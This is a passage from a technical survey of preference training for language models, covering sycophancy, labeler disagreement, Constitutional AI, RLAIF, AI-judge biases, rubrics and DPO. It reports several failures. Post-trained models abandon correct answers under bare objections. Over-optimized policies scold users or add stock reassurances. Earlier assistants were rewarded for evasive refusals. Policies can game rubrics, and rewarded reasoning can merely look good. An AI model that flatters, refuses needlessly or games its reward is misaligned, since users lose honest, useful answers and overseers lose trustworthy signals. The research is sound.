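Yao and colleagues therefore measured the initial lead and the shift separately, on multiple-choice questions, for 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found two behaviors with different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. This is often sensible, and it presumably comes from text in which professors tend to be right. After a bare objection, however, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident.

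Some of the post-trained versions had only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause of giving in to objections, though it may make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the increase occurred at the preference stage. They also describe attempts to reduce sycophancy by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Such a penalty corrects what the reward model favors, but a policy may have learned sycophancy from another source.

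There is also no agreed line between sycophancy and reasonable deference. A model is right to change its answer if the user has a valid point. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that research on sycophancy does not check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### One score for people who disagree

Most people would consider length bias and sycophancy errors. Disagreement among labelers is harder to treat as an error, since two people can want different answers without either being mistaken, but a standard reward model still gives each answer one score regardless of who is judging it.

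Suppose answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B to 70% of people, and B is worth 3 points more than A to the other 30%. On average, B is better by 0.2 points. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time, so A wins 52.6% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores A 0.10 points higher than B.

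The ranking has reversed because a choice between two answers shows little about how strongly a person prefers one. Someone with a 3-point preference for B is already almost certain to pick it, so a stronger preference would hardly change the data. Optimization then exaggerates the result. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, as in the summarization project, the best policy multiplies A's odds against B by e^(0.10/0.05), or about 8, so a near-even split among people becomes a policy that mostly gives one answer.

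In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit any allowed policy could give people and the average benefit of the policy the method produces. They proved that RLHF can have far higher distortion than a method that looks for the policy most likely to win comparisons against any other.

Whether averaging is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

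How developers should treat disagreement among labelers depends on the labelers' role. If labelers extend the developers' judgment, disagreement is mostly noise, and the developers can overrule any labeler. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, trained labelers to match the researchers' judgments and checked that they did. If labelers provide evidence about a fact, a majority vote among qualified people is reasonable. If the question is what a community finds offensive, a 70–30 split is the answer, and recording only the majority's choice loses that information. If labelers are meant to have authority, Coyne argues that they would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developers would have to agree to be bound by them. The 40 contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT met neither condition.

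Coyne recommends splitting the labeling into separate questions and choosing a suitable role for each, instead of asking which answer is better overall. A developer could have experts check facts and a representative panel judge offensiveness. This would make the reasons for each label clearer, but someone must still decide how much each question counts toward the reward.

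## AI feedback in place of human labels, 2022–2026

The most direct way to fix a failing reward model is to collect new human comparisons, but people produce them slowly, and old comparisons can become misleading when the instructions change. Anthropic had this problem with its first helpful and harmless assistant, whose training data rewarded flat refusals. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with judgments from a language model that followed a short list of written principles. They called the list a constitution, partly to show that every developer chooses some principles, even if they are unwritten.

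### Rewriting answers by written principles

Constitutional AI has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase. The supervised phase began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything. Anthropic gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the assistant recommends an app.

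A prewritten instruction then asks the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be a crime. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hacking. The rewrite has the same form as the original answer, so the cycle can repeat. The team ran it four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

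They used about 183,000 such prompts, 42,000 written by people and the rest by a model. They then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and the rewritten answers from all four rounds, but not the critiques. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the helpful assistant's answers to about 135,000 ordinary prompts.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. With each further round, a reward model trained on human comparisons scored the responses higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites improved anyway. With the larger models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well, and the team kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

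### Probabilities as labels

In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, usually a base model, receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

A human label records only which answer won. The judge model provides a probability for each option, and Bai and colleagues used these probabilities as soft labels. If the judge gives option A a probability of p, and d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is

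loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

With p = 1, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. With p = 0.7, the loss is lowest at d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so training does not push the two scores further apart than that. A hard label for the same pair would keep pushing them apart, however unsure the judge was. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones.

The team also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing, and used the helpful assistant as the judge because it reasoned better than a base model. The reasoning usually ended with a choice, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflected uncertainty. The team limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target difference at 0.41. Without a limit, the final policy gave more extreme answers.

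The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People had also written the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and many of the harmful prompts. The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

Crowd workers compared the models in open-ended conversations. They found the models trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and more harmless at a given level of helpfulness. Step-by-step judging made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The supervised phase alone produced a model less harmless than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

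However, the setup of this comparison favored AI feedback, because workers in these tests were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels used to train the competing reward model came from the earlier project, where workers had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. The result therefore shows that a developer can change a model's behavior by rewriting a few principles, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

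AI feedback did not prevent over-optimization either. With too much training, the policy scolded users or added stock reassurances, such as "valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage harsh or accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

### RLAIF against RLHF

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared human and AI feedback, which earlier work had not done. For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), the Google team trained one policy on human comparisons and another on AI comparisons of the same pairs. The human labels came from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's work on its first assistant. The AI labeler was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policies and reward models started from the much smaller "extra-small" version.

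The labeler's prompt contained a description of the task, sometimes a few solved examples, the text and the two candidate answers. It ended with "Preferred Response=". The team took the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. In the version that worked best for summaries, the labeler first wrote an explanation, which the team added to the prompt before asking for the choice.

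The AI labeler compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the order can affect the choice. The probabilities from the two comparisons were then averaged. For example, if the labeler gives answer A a 92% chance when A comes first and 18% when A comes second, the label is 55% for A.

With the best prompts, the AI labeler's choices matched human ones for 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in OpenAI's project. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because they had kept only the summary pairs where the human labeler felt confident.

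More elaborate prompting didn't reliably help. Adding eight solved examples to the detailed summary prompt lowered agreement from 77% to 70%. Averaging the choices from 16 sampled explanations also gave worse labels than using the single most likely explanation.

The team then trained reward models on the soft labels and trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. People ranked the policies' outputs.

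| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before adjusting for length, no difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. For summaries, longer text accounts for about half of each method's lead over the SFT model. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the SFT model, so replacing human labels with AI labels did not remove the preference for longer text.

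For harmless dialogue, people judged each answer separately, because the two answers in a pair were often equally safe. They rated 88% of RLAIF's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model.

The reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on AI labels on every task, for example 76% against 68% for helpful dialogue, but the resulting policies performed equally well. In another test, the team trained two summary policies on labels from different prompts. The policy with the less accurate reward model won 59% of comparisons, which is further evidence that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained with it.

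Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, including a second query with the order of the responses reversed. They estimated that a human label cost $0.67 at Google Cloud's prices for human labeling, excluding the cost of training labelers.

### A labeler no stronger than the policy

To test whether a large labeler was simply transferring its knowledge to a small policy, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the extra-small PaLM 2 as the labeler. Its choices matched human choices only 63% of the time, yet people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's in 68% of comparisons. After adjustment for length, the rate was 59%, the same as with the large labeler.

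*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tests a direct version, d-RLAIF, that has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the AI labeler assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10 for every new answer. The trainer takes the average score, weighted by these probabilities, and rescales it to between −1 and 1. If the labeler gives probabilities of 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the average is 7.1 and the reward is 0.36. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but the trainer has to run the labeler on every answer.

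With the extra-small labeler, people preferred the direct version's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and the trained policy beat that model in 66% of comparisons.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of cases, for both people and AI labelers. Switching from pairwise choices to scores can therefore change what a policy learns, even if the judge stays the same.

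### Better labels or a better teacher

Open models such as Zephyr, which learned from AI comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset, soon improved markedly with this kind of training. Developers commonly took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that preference training might help only because it gave the model its first access to GPT-4.

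To check, they trained several open base models in different ways on the same user prompts, taken from conversations that people had shared online. The RLAIF models first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. They then learned, through DPO, from GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers to the other 90%. Each pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, which had worked better than using two from the model. The competing models only learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

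GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training only on GPT-3.5's answers. But training only on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the first-stage answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude was both teacher and judge.

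A small simulation offers an explanation. The team ranked 100 possible answers by quality and assumed that the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating half a million of the teacher's answers produced a better policy than training on half a million correctly labeled pairs of the student's answers, because those pairs contained hardly any very good answers to reinforce.

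The base model also mattered. Mistral 7B, a small open model, reached a win rate of 71% when trained on comparisons of its own answers and 69% when trained on comparisons of Llama 7B's. Llama reached 45% with its own answers and 48% with Mistral's, so comparing better answers helped the weaker model only slightly.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback. People tend to find judging answers easier than writing them, whereas GPT-4 writes good answers easily. Comparing two answers can require more computation from a language model than writing one, because the model has to process both.

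The evaluation may also have favored models trained to imitate GPT-4, because GPT-4 was the judge and language-model judges often prefer text in their own style. The RLAIF models had an advantage too, since they had been trained to produce responses GPT-4 would choose. The results do not show which effect was larger.

Imitation also requires a stronger model to imitate, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. Lee and colleagues' result on helpful dialogue is more relevant to that developer. The starting policy itself was the labeler and people judged the outcome, so a better teacher can't explain the improvement. The objection still holds for many open models trained with GPT-4's labels, whose gains are weak evidence of whether comparisons were the best use of GPT-4.

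### How a model can learn from its own judgments

A model can improve by judging its own answers, even if it doesn't judge them well. Suppose it writes a good answer half the time. In two attempts, both answers are good 25% of the time and exactly one is good 50% of the time. If the model recognizes the good answer in 70% of the mixed pairs, its preferred answer is good 25% + 35% = 60% of the time. Training on those preferences moves the policy toward better answers, as it would with any accuracy above 50% on mixed pairs.

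The same calculation explains the limit in Sharma, Keh and colleagues' simulation. If the model writes a good answer 2% of the time, a judge with the same accuracy raises the share of good answers to just 2.8%, because almost every pair contains two bad answers.

A model's ability to recognize its better answers depends on the task. The generation-verification gap appeared in creative writing but less reliably on factual questions. Sharma, Keh and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad.

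OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which predates the term RLAIF, proposed measuring the gaps between a model's ability to write answers, to tell good answers from bad ones, and to explain what is wrong with an answer. A model that can tell a bad answer from a good one may still be unable to explain why it is bad, which makes the model's judgment hard for a person to check.

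Later methods repeat the process. *Self-Judge* (2024) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a language model scores answers, the scores determine the preference pairs, and DPO trains the model on these pairs over several rounds. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat such training as making a model's behavior consistent with its own evaluations. They point out that consistency alone allows trivial solutions. For instance, a model that rates all its answers as excellent is consistent but learns nothing. They therefore recommend combining the consistency objective with an ordinary objective based on correct answers or an outside reward, or with a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

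### Errors that do not average out

AI judges make mistakes that have little to do with the quality of an answer. Lee and colleagues measured one of these, position bias, by swapping the order of the answers and counting how often the AI labeler still chose the same position.

| PaLM 2 version | Agreement with people on summaries | Same position chosen after the swap | Favored position in those cases |
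|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78% | 18% | First (94%) |
| Small | 74% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| Extra-small | 63% | 56% | Second (99%) |

The extra-small model contradicted itself on more than half of the pairs, yet its labels still trained a better policy. Averaging over both orders probably helped, because it mostly turns a strong position bias into weak labels instead of wrong ones. If position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each order, the average still favors the better answer but is closer to 50%. In the earlier example, a judge would give 92% and 18% if it favored A at 62% and position shifted its log-odds by 2. The average, 55%, still favors A but gives the reward model only a weak training signal.

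Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer answers or its own style, because an answer has the same length and style in either position. How the judge reaches its verdict also matters. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered the prompt itself, criticized the other answers using its own as a reference, and then chose the one it considered "best for humanity". Policies trained on these labels did well on benchmarks, so a judge can be useful without being large or having detailed principles. But a judge that uses its own answer as the standard may penalize a good answer that takes another approach.

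*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI labeler as biased wherever its probability of preferring the first of two answers to a prompt differs from a human labeler's. A human labeler's careless choices do not count as bias under this definition, as long as they reflect that human probability.

Suppose that in a certain kind of comparison, people prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time, but an AI judge prefers it only 45% of the time. With 500 human labels, the estimate of the human rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and more labels would reduce that error. With 100,000 AI labels, the standard error is under 0.2 points, but the estimate approaches 45% instead of 60%. A reward model trained on the AI labels will therefore favor the longer answer, even though people usually prefer the shorter one.

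*ABC-Align* (2026) argues that an AI judge's errors are systematic, so collecting more of its labels cannot average them out, and that removing them requires outside information such as human labels or verified answers. This makes the low price of AI labels less of an advantage than it seems.

Human labels are also biased if they are supposed to measure something other than labelers' preferences. The work on sycophancy and length showed that people tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them. Collecting more votes doesn't fix that. An AI judge can inherit these biases from its training and add others. A single judge model also repeats its errors across the whole dataset, while a varied group of people may disagree about them.

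### Using both kinds of label

One compromise is to combine a few human labels with many AI labels. Lee and colleagues tried the simplest version, training one reward model for summaries on both. The resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. They suggested but did not test other arrangements, such as starting with RLAIF and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers.

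*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a small language model on a set of human-labeled comparisons, then uses it to label a much larger set. This costs less than using a frontier model, and the small model has at least been trained on human choices, but it can still make systematic mistakes.

Developers can use statistical methods to estimate the bias and correct for it. In the example above, a developer could have people and the judge label the same 500 pairs. If people prefer the shorter answer 15 percentage points more often than the judge does on those pairs, the developer adds 15 points to the judge's 45% on the large set and gets 60%, the human rate.

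The corrected estimate is only as precise as the measured difference. If people and the judge agree on 80% of the shared pairs, its standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 points from the human labels alone. If they agree on 70%, the standard error rises to about 2.4 points, so the simple correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Better methods avoid this loss by giving a weak judge less weight, but a weak judge still adds little information.

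*ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels are available. This is a serious limit for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger judge to use. *ABC-Align* still reports gains from its own correction for a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, and the gains were largest where verified labels were scarcest.

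AI can also help the human judge instead of replacing them. In the 2022 study of self-critiquing, people evaluated summaries using critiques written by a model. The critiques helped significantly, even though the task was not especially hard for people. The person still makes the final choice, so this saves less labor than RLAIF, but a misleading critique doesn't become a label unless the person accepts it.

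### From principles to checklists

In Constitutional AI, one randomly drawn principle guides each comparison, and the reward model blends all the results into a single score. Later methods made the rules more specific. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, break a safety policy into statements that a model can check, such as whether an answer lectures the user. A judge model estimates the probability p that each statement is true of the answer, and the trainer adds a weighted sum to the ordinary reward model's score:

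R = r(x, y) + Σ w_k × p_k

Suppose the reward model gives 0.4 to a refusal that lectures the user and 0.2 to a polite one. The statement "the answer lectures the user" has a weight of −0.5, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.9 for the first refusal and 0.1 for the second. Adding the weighted probabilities to the rewards gives −0.05 and 0.15, so the polite refusal now scores higher. If the developer decides lecturing matters less, they can change one weight without asking anyone to compare the answers again.

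Both methods train the model only through rewards based on the rules. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI described in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the rules themselves. First, a model receives a prompt with the relevant safety rules and reasons about them in writing before answering. A judge model that also has the rules filters the results. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a second stage, a judge with access to the rules scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards. That judge is not shown the reasoning, because rewarding it directly might teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

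Rubrics apply the idea beyond safety. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a weighted list of what a good answer should contain. A judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies. A question about chest pain might have a weight of 5 for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that does the first and last gets 7 out of 10. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can verify the answer. Unlike an overall preference, a rubric shows what the answer missed. But a policy can still over-optimize a rubric by learning to mention every item without giving good advice.

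By contrast, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants, with only a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training and has Claude generate training data from it, including answers and rankings of answers. Explanations can guide a model in cases that no rule anticipated, but they leave more room for interpretation than a checklist, and an outsider can't easily test whether a particular label follows from them.

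These methods all shift human judgment away from applying the rules and toward writing them. In Coyne's terms, an AI judge can extend its developers' judgment to new cases, but it can't represent the public as a panel of citizens might. The public can have a say only when people write the rules or check the results. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc for research and wanted a larger group of stakeholders to work on later versions.

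## Direct preference optimization, 2023

RLAIF changed who labels the comparisons, but most versions still trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both steps and trained the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss almost identical to the one used to train reward models. A few lines of algebra show that, in theory, this produces the same policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it worked perfectly.

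### The best policy for a known reward

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, with the sum running over every possible answer y, that is

objective = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Suppose we already know every reward. The best policy then has the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had noted in 2019:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

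Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that β is 1. The factors exp(reward/β) are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

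To see why no policy can do better, write r(y) as β log e^(r(y)/β) and combine the logarithms in the bracket. The bracket becomes −β log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) ). According to the formula for π*, the denominator equals Z × π*(y), so

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is at most β log Z, which only π* reaches.

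| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference | Objective (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| Optimal policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |

B becomes slightly less likely even though its reward is above the reference model's average. An answer gains probability only if its reward is higher than β log Z, which is 1.03 here.

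A year before DPO, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interpreted this formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. The paper pointed out that without the penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even if the rewards perfectly capture what people want. It also separated the choice of a target distribution from the method used to approximate it, such as PPO.

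Developers can't compute π* directly from the formula because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and each of those texts would need a reward.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing Z by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels:

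r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β log( π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

The quantity β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) is the implicit reward. For the optimal policy in the example, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the original reward because it omits the term β log Z. The differences between the rewards are unchanged, so both sets predict that judges will prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time.

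The last step is to replace π*, which nobody knows, with the policy being trained. Using its implicit rewards in the usual reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

In DPO, training the policy to predict the recorded choices is the same as fitting a reward model, and the resulting policy is already the best one for the learned reward.

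Rafailov and colleagues proved that implicit rewards can express any set of Bradley–Terry preferences, provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so many reward functions are interchangeable. Among these, DPO uses the one for which Z equals 1. In the example, subtracting 1.03 from every reward gives that function. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two answers.

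The proof concerns the best possible policy, and real training runs on limited data can depart from it in several ways.

### The effect of β

Halving β to 0.5 squares the factors, so C's advantage over the other answers grows.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0.037 | −1.31 |
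| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 0.163 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.97 | 0.801 | 0.69 |

The implicit rewards are still 1 point apart, so the predicted choices are the same. But the policy has moved further from the reference to produce this gap, and the KL divergence has risen from 0.32 to 0.92. With a smaller β, the same preferences change the model more.

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in most of their experiments. At that value, a difference of 2 points between two implicit rewards requires a difference of 20 between their log-ratios. Long answers can reach this through small changes to each token's probability. If both answers have 100 tokens, it is enough to raise the log probability of each token in the chosen answer by 0.1 and lower that of each token in the rejected answer by 0.1.

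### What one update does

For a single comparison, gradient descent changes the model's weights in proportion to

β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The symbol ∇log π(y) stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log probability of y fastest. The bracket therefore makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

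The middle factor is the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. As in reward model training, it gives the most weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. The β in front scales the whole step.

In the example, the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so all the implicit rewards start at 0. If a judge prefers C to A and β = 1, the weight is 0.5, so a step of size 1 raises C's raw score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5.

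| | Start | After one update | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.179 |
| Probability of B | 0.300 | 0.322 | 0.292 |
| Probability of C | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward of C minus that of A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight of another vote for C over A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

(A real update would also affect B's raw score, because all the answers depend on the same weights.)

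Training stops at the optimal policy, even though the weight there is still 0.12, because judges sometimes prefer A. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of their votes between A and C favor C, each with a weight of 0.12, and the other 12% favor A, each with a weight of 0.88, so the two effects cancel. Training doesn't require a score showing that C is worth 2 points more than A, because how often judges choose C conveys the same information.

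Rafailov and colleagues also tried an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's without this weighting. A log probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the rejected answer's indefinitely. When given Reddit posts to summarize, a model trained this way produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

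### What DPO removes and what it keeps

For each comparison, the trainer computes the log probabilities of both answers under the policy and under the reference model. It uses these four values to compute the loss, then updates the policy. The reference model's values never change, so a developer can compute them once before training.

PPO for InstructGPT needed four networks. DPO drops two of them, the separate reward model and the value network, and the policy generates no new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues suggested that removing the value network also makes training more stable. In their analysis, PPO's value network has to estimate something like β log Z, which measures how well the reference model already does on a prompt. Without a good estimate, the updates vary a lot from one sampled answer to the next. DPO doesn't need this estimate because the term cancels out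 of its loss.

DPO still needs preference labels, a reference model and the Bradley–Terry assumption. It therefore has the same problems as RLHF when labels favor long or flattering answers, and it still assumes one score per answer even when people disagree. Ideally, the answers in the dataset come from the reference model. When the model that wrote a public dataset's answers isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

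DPO also learns only from prompts with labeled answers, whereas PPO can use a reward model to train on any number of other prompts. A DPO policy can in principle score new answers through its implicit reward, but these scores tend to be less accurate than a reward model's. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained both on the same Reddit comparisons in the same order, and the implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested both on five kinds of data unlike the training data and found that the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates whether the difference comes from how each model computes its score.

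PPO for language models also differs from DPO in treating each token as a separate action, whereas Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by treating the whole answer as a single choice. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and Park derived DPO token by token and showed that it can, to some extent, assign credit for a good answer to individual tokens.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that other groups developed around the same time to avoid reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF trains the policy until the chosen answer's log probability is a fixed margin above the rejected one's, and adds a supervised loss on a good answer. RRHF compares several answers by their average log probability per token, but still uses a reward model to rank them. Neither loss includes a reference model. DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective,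 which gave developers a reason to expect similar results from a much simpler procedure.

### The original experiments

The most controlled experiment trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned and how far it had moved from the reference model. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set.

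Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Because that version had a perfect reward model, its lower reward must have come from PPO's failure to find the best policy for that reward, not from errors in a learned reward. The result is good evidence that DPO optimizes the objective well on a small, simple task, but it doesn't show how much better PPO could have done with other settings.

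The summarization experiment used the Reddit comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those written by Reddit users. It preferred DPO's about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. DPO's results also held up better at higher temperatures, where PPO's could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J. (The 61% is not comparable with the same figure in Stiennon and colleagues' study, where people were the judges.)

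Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, so the rejected summaries were essential to DPO's gain. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β for this task and thought DPO might do even better.

To check GPT-4's judgments, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical fields, compared summaries from the two methods and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The standard error would be 3 percentage points if the judgments were independent, but it is probably somewhat larger because most pairs had two judges. The result favors DPO, but not by a wide margin.

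GPT-4's choices in the same comparison depended on the wording of its instructions. When asked only which summary better covered the important points, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When the instructions also asked for concision, the figure rose to 54%. The team used the second version for its main results because it agreed better with people's choices overall. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 tended to favor longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The 7-point change from rewording the instructions is larger than a 4-point lead in win rate.

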